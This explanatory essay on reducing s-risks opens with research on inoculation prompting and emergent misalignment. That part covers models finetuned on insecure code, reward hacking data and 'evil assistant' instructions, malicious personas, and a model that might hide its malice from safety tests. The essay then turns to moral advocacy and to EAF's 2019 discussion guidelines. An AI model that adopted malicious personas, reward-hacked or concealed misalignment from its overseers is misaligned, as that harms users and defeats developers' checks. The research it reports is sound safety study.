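Inoculation prompting is a way to teach a model one behaviour without also teaching it another that appears in the same training data. Tan and colleagues, most of them at CLR, illustrate it with school mathematics. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total. The training answers are all correct, but they are in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on them will normally answer other questions in Spanish and in capitals too.

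The researchers wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish from the training examples. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then removed it after training. The model then almost always answered in English, and often in capitals. When they instead used an instruction to write in capitals, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

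Their explanation is that training changes a model most when an example is surprising to it. A common measure of surprise is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct output. Suppose that without the instruction, the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001. The surprise is then 6.9, and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. With the instruction, the probability might be 0.9 and the surprise only 0.1, so training pushes it only weakly towards Spanish. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to use them.

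To prevent emergent misalignment, the researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when finetuning models on examples of insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular taste. They asked each finetuned model eight open questions 100 times each and had another model grade the answers. Models trained with the instruction gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the same data without it, though they still gave some. They also kept the specific behavior they were trained on. For example, models trained on insecure code still wrote it.

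The content of the instruction matters, since a placebo about writing code that did not mention any flaws had no such effect. Inoculation might also explain why the educational context in the original study prevented misalignment, because that context gives another reason for the code to be insecure.

The method has several weaknesses:

- The bad behaviour can return. When the researchers told models from the educational experiment that they were teaching a class on cybersecurity, the models gave some misaligned answers, although the instruction didn't mention malice.
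- Small changes in wording matter. In a smaller Qwen model inoculated against Spanish, 35 percent of answers were in capitalised English under a standard instruction. The figure rose to 75 percent when the researchers added "Be concise".
- It can affect behaviour that developers want to keep. GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals less well when the researchers inoculated it against Spanish.
- The experiments used only finetuning on example answers. Tan and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

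Inoculation also requires developers to know which bad trait to name. This is easy with insecure code but would have been hard with the recorder solos if Woodruff had not already known what they would do. A general instruction about malice worked in that case, so developers may not have to identify the exact problem in advance, but they would still have to suspect that something was wrong with the data.

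### Can competition teach spite?

Competition is another possible source of malice. Althaus and Baumann warned in 2020 that AI systems might develop something like malevolence if it helped them during training. CLR has since tested whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful in other situations. In these games the total payoff is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss. CLR had not published the results by December 2025. It had begun by studying how a model's representation of its goals early in training affects its later behaviour.

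A short calculation shows why these games could be a problem. Suppose two players always share 10 points, and an agent values its own points x minus s times the other player's points. A selfish agent has s = 0, a spiteful one has a positive s and an altruistic one has a negative s. The other player gets 10 − x, so the agent's value is

x − s(10 − x) = (1 + s)x − 10s.

For any s above −1, this increases with x. Selfish, spiteful and mildly altruistic agents therefore play the game the same way, and the training rewards them equally. They differ only outside the game, where the points need not add up to 10. The table shows how three such agents value three options.

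| Option (own points, other's points) | Selfish, s = 0 | Spiteful, s = 1 | Mildly altruistic, s = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Deprive the other (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pay to hurt the other (4, −10) | 4 | 14 | −1 |

The spiteful agent gives up a point to hurt the other player, while the altruistic agent prefers to share. The selfish agent is indifferent between the first two options. Constant-sum games therefore neither reward spite as such nor discourage it. What a model learns from them depends on which attitude it picks up most easily. The unpopular-taste experiment is a reason for concern because the model learned more than its training data required. But a model that starts with a helpful persona could equally remain mildly altruistic.

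### From a chat to astronomical suffering

The finetuning experiments are good evidence that narrow training can make a model give malicious answers. Several teams have found the effect in different models and with different data. What these answers show about the model is much less certain.

The grading in these experiments does not separate malice from other faults. Tan and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 out of 100 for alignment. One commenter on Woodruff's post gave the example of a model that recommends an unsafe way to clear a jammed gun. Such advice could come from a wish to hurt the user or from incompetence. And a model that wants to rule humanity doesn't necessarily want anyone to suffer. None of these experiments measures whether a model would choose more suffering over less when it gains nothing else from the choice, which matters most for s-risks.

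The answers may also come from a role the model plays only briefly. When OpenAI repeated the original experiment, its model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". This supports the idea that the model adopts a persona but does not show how long the persona would last. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict a model's score on a question from its internal activity before the narrow finetuning.

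Carrying out a plan requires consistency. If a model had a 20 percent chance of acting maliciously at each step, independently of the other steps, it would do so ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts. But the steps may not be independent, because a model that adopts a malicious persona at the start of a task might keep it to the end. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with tests that grade single answers.

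Even a stable malicious persona would have to survive further training and the company's safety tests. The system would also need enough power to act without human permission, and its goal of causing suffering would have to persist as it became more capable. The chat experiments provide no evidence on any of these steps. Openly malicious answers may even reduce the danger, because developers can notice them before releasing a model. A model that hid its malice would be more dangerous, like the self-controlled psychopaths who worry Althaus and Baumann.

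Several of these steps are unnecessary if an AI has a malicious human owner. The owner already has a lasting wish to cause suffering and may already have power, and an AI that reliably follows instructions would help them act on that wish. Inoculation does not prevent this, because Tan and colleagues could still bring out the unwanted behaviour with suitable instructions. Keeping sadists and fanatics from controlling powerful AI would therefore still be necessary even if developers could rule out malicious personas entirely.

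## Changing values and institutions, and the choice between broad and AI-targeted work

Keeping sadists and fanatics away from powerful AI would not be enough if everyone else were indifferent to digital minds. Broad strategies try to improve values, institutions or knowledge without relying on one scenario. In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reasons that an s-risk can only occur if the agents who hold most of the power in the long-term future lack the motivation to prevent it. Giving them that motivation would therefore reduce every type of s-risk, including those nobody has thought of yet. This reasoning is a little too simple, because agents in a commitment race can end up with a disaster they all wanted to avoid. But it explains why someone might work on values before knowing what form the danger will take.

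The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is the main organization doing this work, though it also studies how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to the worst outcomes. CRS complains in its *Strategic Plan* that research on the long-term future is mostly about existential risk or AI safety and has often neglected the suffering-focused perspective.

### Widening moral concern

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they take into account. Expanding it to farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds is mainly a way to prevent incidental s-risks. Suppose a company needs ten billion digital workers, and a design that cannot suffer costs 2 percent more to run. An owner who doesn't care about digital minds will choose the cheaper design. Advocates hope to get some people to care now, so that they pass on the attitude or turn it into law. When the choice arises, the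 owner, the customers or a regulator may then insist on the design that cannot suffer.

Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), suggests that fairly little concern could prevent much suffering. Society cares little about farm animals, but it still stuns them before slaughter and has basic welfare laws, and he thinks these measures prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. A committed minority might similarly win precautions for digital minds that are easy to adopt. But the concern has to extend to the actual victims. Most people care about dogs and cats but do nothing for farm animals, which are much easier to sympathise with than computer programs.

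The Sentience Institute, which studies moral circle expansion, tentatively prefers this strategy to work on AI alignment. It argues that the kind of civilisation humanity spreads into space depends heavily on people's moral values and behaviour.

Wider moral concern could also increase suffering, as Vinding argues in "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering", part of the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023). One reason, which CLR also gives, is that people who see digital minds as valuable may want to create many more of them. Suppose an indifferent civilisation runs 1 trillion digital minds, of which 10 percent are miserable, and a more caring one runs 20 trillion, of which 1 percent are miserable. The more caring civilisation has a smaller share of miserable minds but twice as many of them, 200 billion instead of 100 billion.

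### Promoting suffering-focused ethics

People with suffering-focused views would be less likely to make that mistake, since they don't think creating happy minds makes up for creating miserable ones. This is one reason CRS promotes such views as well as concern for all sentient beings. The most extensive defence of these views is Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), which includes a chapter on why it is wrong to create happiness if doing so also creates suffering.

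In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding adds that altruists who never clarify their values may do harm by their own standards. Someone who hasn't considered whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering could spend a career working towards a future they would reject.

CLR sees two dangers in promoting suffering-focused ethics. People who disagree may respond by promoting their own values, so the efforts cancel out. Some converts may also conclude that they should reduce suffering by whatever means they calculate to be best, even though their models of the world are bound to be flawed. CLR therefore advises advocates to present neglected arguments and thought experiments in a way that open-minded people would welcome even if they disagree.

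Another option is to argue against retribution, the idea that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. This could help against fanatics, whom the other appeals may not reach because someone who wants sinners to burn forever already knows they would suffer and approves of it.

### Reforming politics

The case for political reform is that a minority can protect powerless beings if others are willing to bargain. CRS has studied changes that would make compromise and international cooperation more likely, such as reducing polarisation. Vinding wrote a book on the subject, *Reasoned Politics* (2022).

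Suppose 5 percent of the members of a parliament care strongly about digital minds, and the rest hardly care. If the parties trade votes, the 5 percent can support someone else's tax reform in return for a welfare rule that the others have little reason to oppose. In a polarised parliament, a party with a secure majority may pass its whole programme without making any deals. But polarisation can also help a small party. If two hostile blocs are almost equal in size, the 5 percent hold the balance of power and may get more than they would if the blocs worked together.

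Reform might also reduce s-risks in ways that don't depend on votes for digital minds. It might keep malevolent people out of power and help countries cooperate. CLR expects such cooperation to slow the technological races that make conflict between AI systems more likely. These effects seem plausible, though many steps separate a new voting system from less suffering in the distant future.

### Preparing people to act later

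Even if nobody can do much about s-risks directly today, people can still prepare those who will act later and have less time to respond. CLR suggests writing detailed guides to the risk factors and studying subjects such as history, game theory and machine learning. It also recommends promoting cooperation, because a movement on good terms with other groups is more likely to last.

The fellowships of both organisations and the regular in-person meet-ups that CRS planned for 2026 serve this purpose. CRS also offers Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), an introduction to s-risks, as an audiobook and a free video. Such work is useful only if the people it attracts are still around and interested when an opportunity comes.

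### Is moral advocacy a waste of effort?

Moral advocacy means promoting moral values that one considers beneficial. Tomasik made a mathematical argument for it in April 2013, in Reducing Suffering's *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*. Suppose N people compete to decide what the future looks like, and U of them share a particular ideal. Let P be the probability that humans colonise space. If the ideal future is worth 1, every other future is worth roughly 0, and each competitor has an equal chance of prevailing, the expected value is

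P × U/N.

Raising either P or U by 1 percent raises this value by 1 percent, so an altruist should work on whichever they can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, but might increase the number of people with an unusual ideal by between 1 and 10 percent. The advantage disappears once the ideal is popular. If it already had 50 million supporters out of 500 million competitors, winning another 50,000 would increase its support by only 0.1 percent.

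Tomasik's example was the wish, which he did not share, to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The comparison with extinction doesn't carry over neatly to s-risks, because someone who only wants to prevent suffering gains nothing from a higher P. But the point about rare views does carry over, since it is probably easier to double the number of people who worry about digital minds than the number who worry about nuclear war.

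Two months later, Christiano (2013) replied in *Against moral advocacy* that changing society's long-term values "would not be particularly desirable" even if it were possible. As Baumann summarises the argument, spreading values is often zero-sum, because when one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones, and nothing changes overall.

In an invented example of the problem, two groups can each spend their budget on promoting their own values or on a project both want, such as preventing wars between AI systems. A group that promotes its values gains 4 units and the other loses 4, because they compete for the same converts. Each budget spent on the shared project gives each group 3 units. The table shows what one group gains.

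| | The other group promotes its values | The other group funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| This group promotes its values | 0 | 7 |
| This group funds the shared project | −1 | 6 |

Promotion gives a group 1 unit more whatever the other group does. But if both groups choose promotion, they get nothing instead of 6 units each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's arguments, but he later added a note to his own essay saying that he now disagrees with it insofar as it encourages groups to act selfishly in such dilemmas. He also finds the case for compromise more persuasive than he once did. He still defends advocacy that uses arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about.

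Baumann is less willing to give up advocacy. He points out that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. Turning an egoist into an altruist harms hardly anyone. Advocacy also makes people think about ethics, which should help every group whose values hold up under reflection. Because the groups keep dealing with each other, they can all promote their values and still negotiate a compromise later, as parties do in parliament.

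These replies are convincing when most people are indifferent to the cause, as they are to digital minds. They are weaker for suffering-focused ethics, because a student who becomes a negative utilitarian could have become a classical utilitarian instead, and classical utilitarians may regard that as a loss. Baumann doubts that such competition matters much, because few people have the necessary intuitions. But he concedes that people often adopt the values they encounter first, which gives rival groups a reason to try to reach them before others do.

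Critics also doubt that advocacy has lasting effects. Christiano estimated that persuading another 10 percent of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1 percent through its effect on far-future values. Technology may shape values more than argument does. Baumann asks whether slavery ended because abolitionists campaigned against it or because industry made slave labor obsolete. He suspects that values and technology influence each other, since concern for animals speeds up the development of cultivated meat. Even if values later drift back, the people whom advocates persuade now could influence AI before then.

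Advocacy would be unnecessary if people were going to arrive at good values anyway. One reason to hope they will is that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is sceptical that such agreement makes moral convergence likely. For instance, we cannot predict how people will treat a digital mind from their agreement about health.

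### Why EAF chose research

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which ran CLR under its old name, turned away from public advocacy partly because of other longtermists' reactions. In late 2019 EAF explained that people focused on existential risk and people focused on s-risks had collaborated little until 2018, although they shared some philosophical views and an interest in AI. EAF believed that this had reduced engagement with its work on s-risks.

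EAF repeatedly asked others in the community for feedback. In response, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, and it encouraged others concerned about s-risks to do the same. It also said it considered research more pressing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback influenced this decision. In the same period, it agreed to guidelines for discussing the long-term future.

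Some evidence suggests that the change helped EAF reach AI researchers. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 people from leading institutes and companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. On average, they rated the workshop about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. People who accept such an invitation are more sympathetic than most, but a public campaign for suffering-focused ethics probably would not have attracted many of them.

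One reader of EAF's plans suggested having one organisation for s-risk research and another that emphasised suffering-focused views. CRS took up much of the second role the following year.

### How to choose between broad and AI-targeted work

Broad and AI-targeted strategies lie on a spectrum, and CLR's guide leaves open which are better under deep uncertainty. Baumann wrote in 2017 that he was "fairly agnostic", though he suspected the best efforts to shape technology could achieve more than advocacy. The choice depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives, whether early choices become permanent, how predictable the scenarios are, how well people can measure progress, and how the work could backfire.

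A campaign that takes forty years to change people's attitudes will come too late if companies build transformative AI within ten. CLR's guide cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2059. That would leave time for slow social change, but the survey predates much of the recent progress in AI. People who expect transformative AI within a few years could still try to influence the small number of people who build it, which Baumann calls a promising way to combine broad and AI-targeted work.

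Neither organisation cites shorter AI timelines in its published plans for 2026 as a reason for changing course. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) plans to make requests of AI companies about safe Pareto improvements, and it wants a community coordinator who would focus on members with connections to those companies. Both would make sense if time were short, but CLR presents them as part of building up its existing programmes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's fellowship, book and meet-ups are likely to take effect more slowly.

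AI-targeted work can have a lasting effect if it changes an early choice that then becomes permanent. Such lock-in can help or hurt advocacy. Tomasik thought that human values would very likely be lost to drift or competition unless some powerful system preserved them. Advocates therefore do best if lock-in comes after they have won people over but before attitudes change again. If it comes sooner, a company or government may already have fixed the values they hoped to improve. CLR considers institutional reform particularly useful if lock-in is unlikely to happen soon or nobody can prevent it.

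Baumann argues that the difficulty of predicting the future favours broad work. A targeted intervention relies on a fairly detailed forecast, and is very unlikely to work just as well if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a measure against AI extortion helps only if AI turns out to be decisive (80 percent likely), rival systems threaten each other (50 percent) and developers adopt the measure (10 percent). If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance that the measure helps is 4 percent.

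People with better values can respond to many different scenarios, but advocacy works only if it attracts more support than opposition, its converts act sensibly, and human values still influence the future. As an example of how converts can go wrong, Baumann describes animal rights advocates who support preserving wilderness, although wild animals suffer there. If an uncontrolled AI takes over, human values may no longer matter, so even the broadest advocacy depends partly on how AI develops.

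AI researchers can measure progress sooner by counting a model's malicious answers before and after a change in training, whereas advocates may wait decades to see whether a new attitude lasts. Baumann also points out that it is hard to say who deserves credit for a moral change that took several generations. But fewer malicious answers in a chat may have little to do with s-risks, and researchers could neglect more important problems because these answers are easy to count.

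### A backfire case for each side

Wider moral concern could give threateners a new target. Suppose a government would lose 4 units of value by giving in to a demand, and someone threatens to torture a billion digital minds unless it does. If the government regards that torture as a loss of only 1 unit, it will refuse, and the threat is pointless. If advocates have convinced it that the loss would be 40 units, it may give in. A threatener then has a reason to make the threat, and perhaps to carry it out if the government refuses.

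Whether the advocacy is still worthwhile depends on how much more suffering a carried-out threat would cause than indifference would. Suppose the advocacy reduces the probability of an incidental s-risk of 100 units from 10 to 5 percent, which prevents 5 units of suffering in expectation, but raises the probability that someone carries out a threat from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If the threat would cause 1,000 units of suffering, the increase adds 1 unit in expectation and the advocacy does good overall, but if it would cause 10,000, the increase adds 10 and the advocacy does harm. Surrogate goals could reduce this danger by deflecting threats, so technical work might make it safer to widen the moral circle.

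AI-targeted work such as alignment research could help a tyrant, since a sadistic owner can do more harm with an AI that reliably follows instructions. CLR's guide lists this danger alongside near misses and adds that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life through space without preventing its misery. CLR therefore thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks.

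CLR regards technical research on cooperation between AI systems as arguably more robust. It also suggests that AI companies strengthen their security and internal checks to prevent malevolent people from taking control of their systems. In general, CLR expects targeted work to backfire less often than broad work because it changes fewer things, and those changes are easier to understand. But technical projects such as alignment research can still have very broad effects.

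### When an intervention is robust

According to CLR's guide, an intervention against s-risks must reliably prevent something that s-risks require, the outcome must depend on what people do in the near term, and the improvement must last. A law that protects digital minds, for example, fails this test if the next government repeals it or if lawmakers would have passed it anyway.

In 2025 CLR developed methods for judging whether its work on personas and SPIs would reduce s-risks or make them worse. It also wrote a memo distinguishing several aspects of what makes an intervention "robust". Much of this research remains unpublished and mainly supports CLR's other projects. For 2026, CLR planned to watch for real-world developments that would show it was time to put its ideas into practice.

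One hypothetical development of this kind is that AI companies begin to let their systems negotiate binding agreements with each other. If CLR made its requests long before then, companies might see no use for them or adopt a crude version. But if it waited much longer, the systems might already have settled into dangerous ways of bargaining. Waiting for better evidence is therefore risky too, especially if AI develops quickly.

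### If nobody can predict the effects

Research on robustness assumes that people can eventually tell which interventions help. Clifton, CLR's former director, came to doubt this. Suppose an intervention prevents 10 units of suffering if it works and causes 10 if it backfires. If the probability that it works is p, the expected benefit is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

At a probability of 55 percent, the expected benefit is 1 unit. But if the evidence is so vague that any probability from 45 to 60 percent seems reasonable, the expected benefit could be anywhere from −1 to 2 units. Multiplying the stakes by a billion increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, but it remains unclear whether the expected benefit is positive or negative.

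An altruist could act on a best guess, such as the middle of the range. At 52.5 percent, the expected benefit is 0.5 units, so the intervention looks worthwhile. People often make decisions on weak evidence, and refusing to choose a number does not avoid the decision. However, whether the intervention looks worthwhile depends on a few percentage points for which nobody has good evidence.

This problem affects both broad and AI-targeted work. Some people who learn about s-risks could later join a reckless project or spread ideas that a malicious person finds useful, even though teaching them may seem safer than changing an AI system. When advocates give their successors more freedom to respond to unexpected events, the successors' actions also become harder to predict.

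Someone who finds all these effects unpredictable could instead choose work with clearer near-term benefits, such as improving the lives of farm animals. That work also affects the distant future in unknown ways, but the animals' relief is a reason to do it that does not depend on predicting the far future. Most work on s-risks has no comparable near-term benefit.

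## The 2019 agreement on how to discuss the long-term future

In 2019, while the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was moving from advocacy to research, it agreed with other longtermists on how both sides would write about the future. EAF asked people concerned about suffering to take more care with the claim that the future will be bad. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, in turn asked other longtermists to acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity survived. That July, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million.

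### Why people with different values might trade

The agreement was an attempt at moral cooperation, which means taking account of the values of people one disagrees with, expecting both sides to gain. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two groups racing to build the first human-level AI, with the winner controlling the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value is 50.

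They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. If each side considers this about 60 percent as good as complete victory, both do better than they would by racing.

The trade works because each side can satisfy its most important wishes with only part of the resources. But someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would rather gamble than trade. Half of all matter would give them only a quarter of the value of having it all, while an even chance of having it all is worth half of that value. Tomasik thought that such agents were rare.

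He also thought that the terms of a compromise depend on power, because each side compares an offer with what it could expect from continuing to fight. He admitted that this amounts to "might makes right" and saw no way to avoid it. A small movement that expects to grow should therefore be careful not to settle early for too little.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) applied the idea to everyday life. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes their moral views, but both think the deal makes the world better.

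Such a deal requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she can check from time to time. She also has to believe that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this "counterfactual trust". Contracts don't help with it, and it is harder to establish because even Paul may not know what he would have done.

Tomasik's later essay *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends helping people with other values whenever this requires little sacrifice, and stopping if they don't cooperate. Groups usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a group that ignores the others' interests now may be worse off later. A reputation for fairness is also useful, and people may one day come to share the values they now reject. Tomasik had already proposed a compromise on space colonisation,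 and in this essay asks supporters of colonisation to concentrate on making settlement more humane instead of more likely.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends the case for cooperation to distant civilisations. It argues that if some of their inhabitants make decisions much as we do, taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us. EAF's guidelines mention this among the reasons to cooperate, although the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject says it is not currently a research priority.

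An invented example shows what two groups of longtermists could gain by changing how they write. One group mainly wants to prevent suffering, and the other mainly wants a large, flourishing future.

| Concession | Value to the suffering-focused group | Value to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering-focused group tones down its pessimism | −2 | +5 |
| The other group writes more about terrible futures | +6 | −1 |
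| Both | +4 | +4 |

Neither group would make its concession for nothing, but if both do, each is 4 units better off.

### What EAF asked of people worried about suffering

EAF first wrote its guidelines in March 2019 and updated them in September. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, wanted as few people as possible to hold three beliefs at the same time:

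- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always do whatever has the best expected consequences from one's own point of view, even if it goes against common-sense rules and the values of most other people.
- One should take one's beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who held all three views might decide to help cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. EAF knew of no specific case of this, but it thought suspicion alone would damage the field, because AI safety researchers and donors would stop trusting anyone who worked on s-risks.

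EAF already discouraged the second belief, and it regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism. It therefore decided to do less to spread the first. Suppose that 5 percent of an essay's readers hold the second belief, 20 percent hold the third, and the beliefs are independent. If the essay convinces 100 readers that the future will be bad, on average one of them will hold all three beliefs (100 × 0.05 × 0.2). If it convinces 300 readers, the average rises to three.

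The guidelines were controversial because this reasoning applies whether or not the first belief is true. Following them meant saying less about a philosophical position because of what a few readers might do with it.

The guidelines recommended that writers avoid leading anyone to contemplate causing extinction, preferably by discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. Writers should reconsider publishing a text if the dangerous ideas were central to it. They could also share a draft privately with other researchers, as EAF did with other sensitive work.

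Writers who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions should "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their own views. They should add, where appropriate, that many effective altruists accept these arguments. EAF suggested citing Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, and Theron Pummer's *The Worseness of Nonexistence*. It also recommended emphasising uncertainty about which moral view is right.

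The third recommendation was to promote compromise and to consider mentioning other ways of improving the long-term future, such as preventing extinction. The fourth was to use vivid descriptions of suffering only where essential to the point, and to put them in context. EAF feared that such descriptions could provoke rash decisions and make particular disasters seem more likely than they were.

All this applied to personal blogs, social media and talks as well as scholarly publications. A checklist for writers included imagining their "least sophisticated reader", and Vollmer and Gloor offered to comment on drafts. EAF also planned, by the end of 2019, to narrow its definition of s-risks to the scenarios with the greatest expected harm.

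EAF wanted writers to put honesty first when they could not reconcile it with cooperation, and nothing in the guidelines called for lying. But even if every sentence is honest, a writer can still mislead readers by leaving out a conclusion they would want to know.

### What Beckstead asked of other longtermists

According to Vollmer and colleagues, Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) in response to their document. The guidelines list five organisations that endorsed them: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy. Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also endorsed them as individuals.

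EAF had said that Beckstead also hoped to reach two organisations at the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Neither is on the list of endorsers, although Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute.

Beckstead asked longtermists to acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity avoids early extinction. His examples included failures of AI alignment, conflict between AI systems and a world ruled according to flawed principles. He also asked writers not to give the impression that longtermism is only about extinction, or that survival guarantees a nearly ideal future.

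They should also state the assumptions that people focused on suffering might reject. One is that it is very valuable for many happy generations to exist instead of none. Another is that future lives will be good on average.

EAF most wanted longtermists to also discuss ways to prevent astronomical harm, such as designing AI so that its failures cause less suffering. Beckstead attached three conditions to this request. Writers had to feel comfortable discussing these ideas and think it plausibly helpful, the audience had to be open to unusual ideas, and the writers had to follow EAF's guidelines.

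Like EAF, Beckstead wanted truth to take priority over cooperation. He did not want anyone to treat an idea as more plausible than they thought it was, to cite work that did not deserve it, or to support proposals they found unpromising.

Both documents contain the same passage condemning severe violence in the name of doing good. In Beckstead's clearest example, someone robs a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause. The passage does not cover a charity director who lies to donors, which is wrong but not violent. Both documents also include a request that readers report anyone who advocates or is seriously considering such violence, although considering it would not by itself be a reason to exclude someone from the community.

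The table compares the main requests.

| Subject | EAF's request to suffering-focused writers | Beckstead's request to other longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| How good the future will be | Say less about it being bad overall | Acknowledge that it may be bad even if humanity survives |
| Moral disagreement | Present the best opposing arguments, and mention how many people accept them | State the assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
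| Opposing literature | Consider citing it | Read four texts on s-risks and suffering-focused priorities |
| Practical work | Write about how to reduce s-risks | Discuss this too, if the audience is receptive |
| Extremism | Emphasise cooperation and moral uncertainty | Do the same |

Suffering-focused writers accepted some limits on arguing for their most distinctive conclusion, while other longtermists gave up the simpler, more attractive message that humanity only has to survive to have a wonderful future. They could still argue that this future was overwhelmingly valuable, as long as they added that it was not guaranteed.

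EAF saw some benefits quickly. Its staff commented on important texts by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, which they expected to be among the most widely read works on longtermism. A small organisation could hardly have reached so many readers with its own essays. Beckstead also invited several people to EAF's research retreat in May 2019.

### A grant for shared objectives

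Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel investigated the $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to EAF in July 2019. The grant was for research and general operations over two years. Spread evenly, it came to $500,000 a year, about half of the $994,000 that EAF budgeted for 2020.

On its public page about the grant, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), Open Philanthropy said it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it liked some of the projects without reservation.

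A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, describes this in almost the same words. The funder was therefore open about wanting to influence how its grantees approached the long-term future, but the grant page does not mention either set of guidelines or what EAF had agreed to do.

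### What Knutsson documented

In 2019, Simon Knutsson was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute. That October, *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* (Knutsson, 2019) argued that a large grant and unpublished rules were being used together to suppress pessimistic philosophy.

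His best evidence is a series of messages from Torges, then EAF's co-executive director. On 18 July, Torges sent him both documents and described them as a "coordinated effort". He wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but expected the discussion to improve because more widely read authors would take its concerns into account.

Eight days later, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. In the paper, Knutsson responds to the objection that negative utilitarians should want to destroy the world. He argues that traditional utilitarians face a similar problem, since their theory could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Knutsson refused to make the changes, and Torges did not pursue the matter.

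On the same day, Torges asked if he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson did not feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, "similar to [the Global Priorities Institute's] reservations". Knutsson agreed to let Torges pass this on as one of his reasons. On 29 July, Knutsson proposed that the Foundational Research Institute remove him from its website, which it did.

Other claims depend on Knutsson's account of conversations and messages he does not quote. He says EAF essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He gathered that Open Philanthropy might not have made its grant without the guidelines, and that Beckstead had been involved in the part that discourages pessimism. According to Knutsson, Vollmer wrote to him that he might have discouraged someone from posting a forum question about the paper's argument if the post had used the phrase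 "world destruction".

In another case, Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar on whether human extinction would be good overall. Knutsson does not know what Torges said. He writes that it would have been fine to warn the professor to phrase things carefully because of possible extremists, but he worried that EAF might try to silence people.

### What he inferred

Knutsson therefore suspected that the grant was partly meant to silence certain views. He pointed out that Beckstead had an interest in the matter. Beckstead's thesis defends the claim that the future has astronomically great expected value if humanity may survive for a very long time. EAF's guidelines discouraged advocacy of nearly the opposite view and suggested citing that thesis and work by several of his colleagues.

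This was a conflict of interest. Readers of an essay that followed the guidelines could not have known that the author's choice of arguments and references might reflect an agreement involving a funder. But it does not show that Beckstead was insincere about the danger of violence, because someone who believes the future is immensely valuable has good reason to fear people who want to prevent it.

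Knutsson doubted that violence was the whole explanation, because Beckstead and several of the endorsers had themselves promoted ideas close to utilitarianism, which can also seem to justify killing. Beckstead's guidelines partly address this by warning longtermists that naive consequentialism can cause direct harm and recommending texts on why even consequentialists should behave well.

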